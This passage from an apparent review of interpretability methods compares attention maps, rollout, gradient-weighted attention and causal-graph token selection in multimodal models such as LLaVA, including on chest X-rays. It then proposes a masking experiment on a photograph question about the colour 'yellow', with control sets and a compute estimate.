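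The paper's own method, MedFocus, reached 37.9%. It masks anatomical regions such as the heart or a lung and measures how much the probability of the original answer falls. Masking the region it selected had a much larger effect than masking another region of the same size. But occlusion also intervenes on the image and did far worse, so part of MedFocus's advantage must come from dividing the X-ray into units that resemble the experts' boxes.

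The filter confirms that the model needed the region, but the model may also have used other evidence. An attention map could therefore score lower for marking evidence that did contribute. This doesn't explain why rollout's maps often missed the verified region altogether.

### Comparing the views

Raw attention best predicted the effects of interventions when researchers compared large groups of tokens at different moments, as Gupta and colleagues did. It was moderately good at ranking image tokens and poor at identifying important heads. This would make sense if an attention weight determines only part of an edge's effect. A head that attends strongly to the image may pass on nothing useful, while a patch that many heads attend to is more likely to contribute useful information.

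The evidence for correcting the weights is strong in small text models and much weaker in large multimodal decoders. Serrano and Smith's gradient rankings changed decisions after fewer removals than attention rankings did, and Chefer and colleagues' relevancy maps beat rollout in removal tests on LXMERT and VisualBERT. But on X-rays, gradient-weighted attention marked almost everything. The removal and X-ray tests measure different things, since a map can rank patches sensibly and still give useless boxes if the threshold is wrong. Corrections with value vectors have better support in current models, mainly from removal tests by Yuan and colleagues.

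The most relevant interventions for causal graphs come from Rohekar and colleagues, who reran BERT and a film recommender and switched off attention heads in an Othello model. No published study appears to have masked the tokens that the causal-graph method selects in a multimodal model and compared the effect with that of masking matched random sets. Neither Stan and colleagues' LLaVA example nor Cheng and colleagues' surgical study reports such a test, and Xiong and colleagues didn't include the method among their 11 methods.

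### The missing experiment

Researchers could run the masking test proposed earlier for the yellow shirt on a few hundred photographs with similar questions, again using LLaVA-1.5-7B. As in the X-ray study, they would first edit the images and keep only cases where recoloring the object changes the answer but recoloring the background doesn't.

For each case, the causal graph would select a set of patches at a search distance chosen in advance. The researchers would block every later position from attending to these patches in all layers, which also closes the route through the question, and record the change in the probability of "yellow". They would repeat this with other sets of the same size:

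| Comparison set | What a larger effect for the graph's set would show |
|---|---|
| The patches with the highest attention | The graph adds something to the attention ranking |
| Random patches from the rest of the 50 candidates | The search chooses well among its candidates |
| Random patches from all 576 | The whole procedure does better than chance |
| The same pattern of patches, shifted elsewhere in the image | The effect doesn't come from the pattern's shape |
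| Patches from the graph for another question about the image | The graph responds to the question |

The most important comparison is with the highest-attention patches, because the extra work of producing the graph is justified only if it does better than they do. The shifted pattern matters because removing a connected set of patches can remove a whole object, while removing scattered patches leaves neighbors that contain much of the same information.

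Researchers can detect effects that don't change the answer by measuring its probability. If masking lowers the probability of "yellow" from 0.98 to 0.70, the model still writes "yellow", but the odds have fallen from 49 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. Researchers should also record the probability of "purple" and other colors, to distinguish a loss of color information from a general disturbance. As a second check, they could patch in vectors from the recolored photograph at the selected positions.

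The researchers should build a graph from each of the 32 heads in the last layer, since nobody has shown that head 24 is typical. With 300 photographs and 100 random sets for each graph, testing the graphs' sets and the random ones would take about 970,000 reruns, or 27 hours at a tenth of a second each. But if the heads are tested separately, each graph would need at least 639 random sets for any head's result to be significant at the 5% level after a standard correction for multiple tests. Choosing one head using a third of the photographs and testing only that head on the rest would take less computation.

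Causal graphs differ from attention rankings in that the search deletes some edges despite their high weights, and masking sets of tokens still wouldn't test this. To test it, researchers could find pairs of patches that receive the same attention from the answer position in the head that produced the graph, where only one patch in each pair has a direct edge to the answer. They would block the two edges in separate runs, in that head alone, and compare the changes in the probability of "yellow". If blocking the deleted edges changed the probability as much as blocking the kept ones, the independence tests would have given no information about which edges the model used in that layer.
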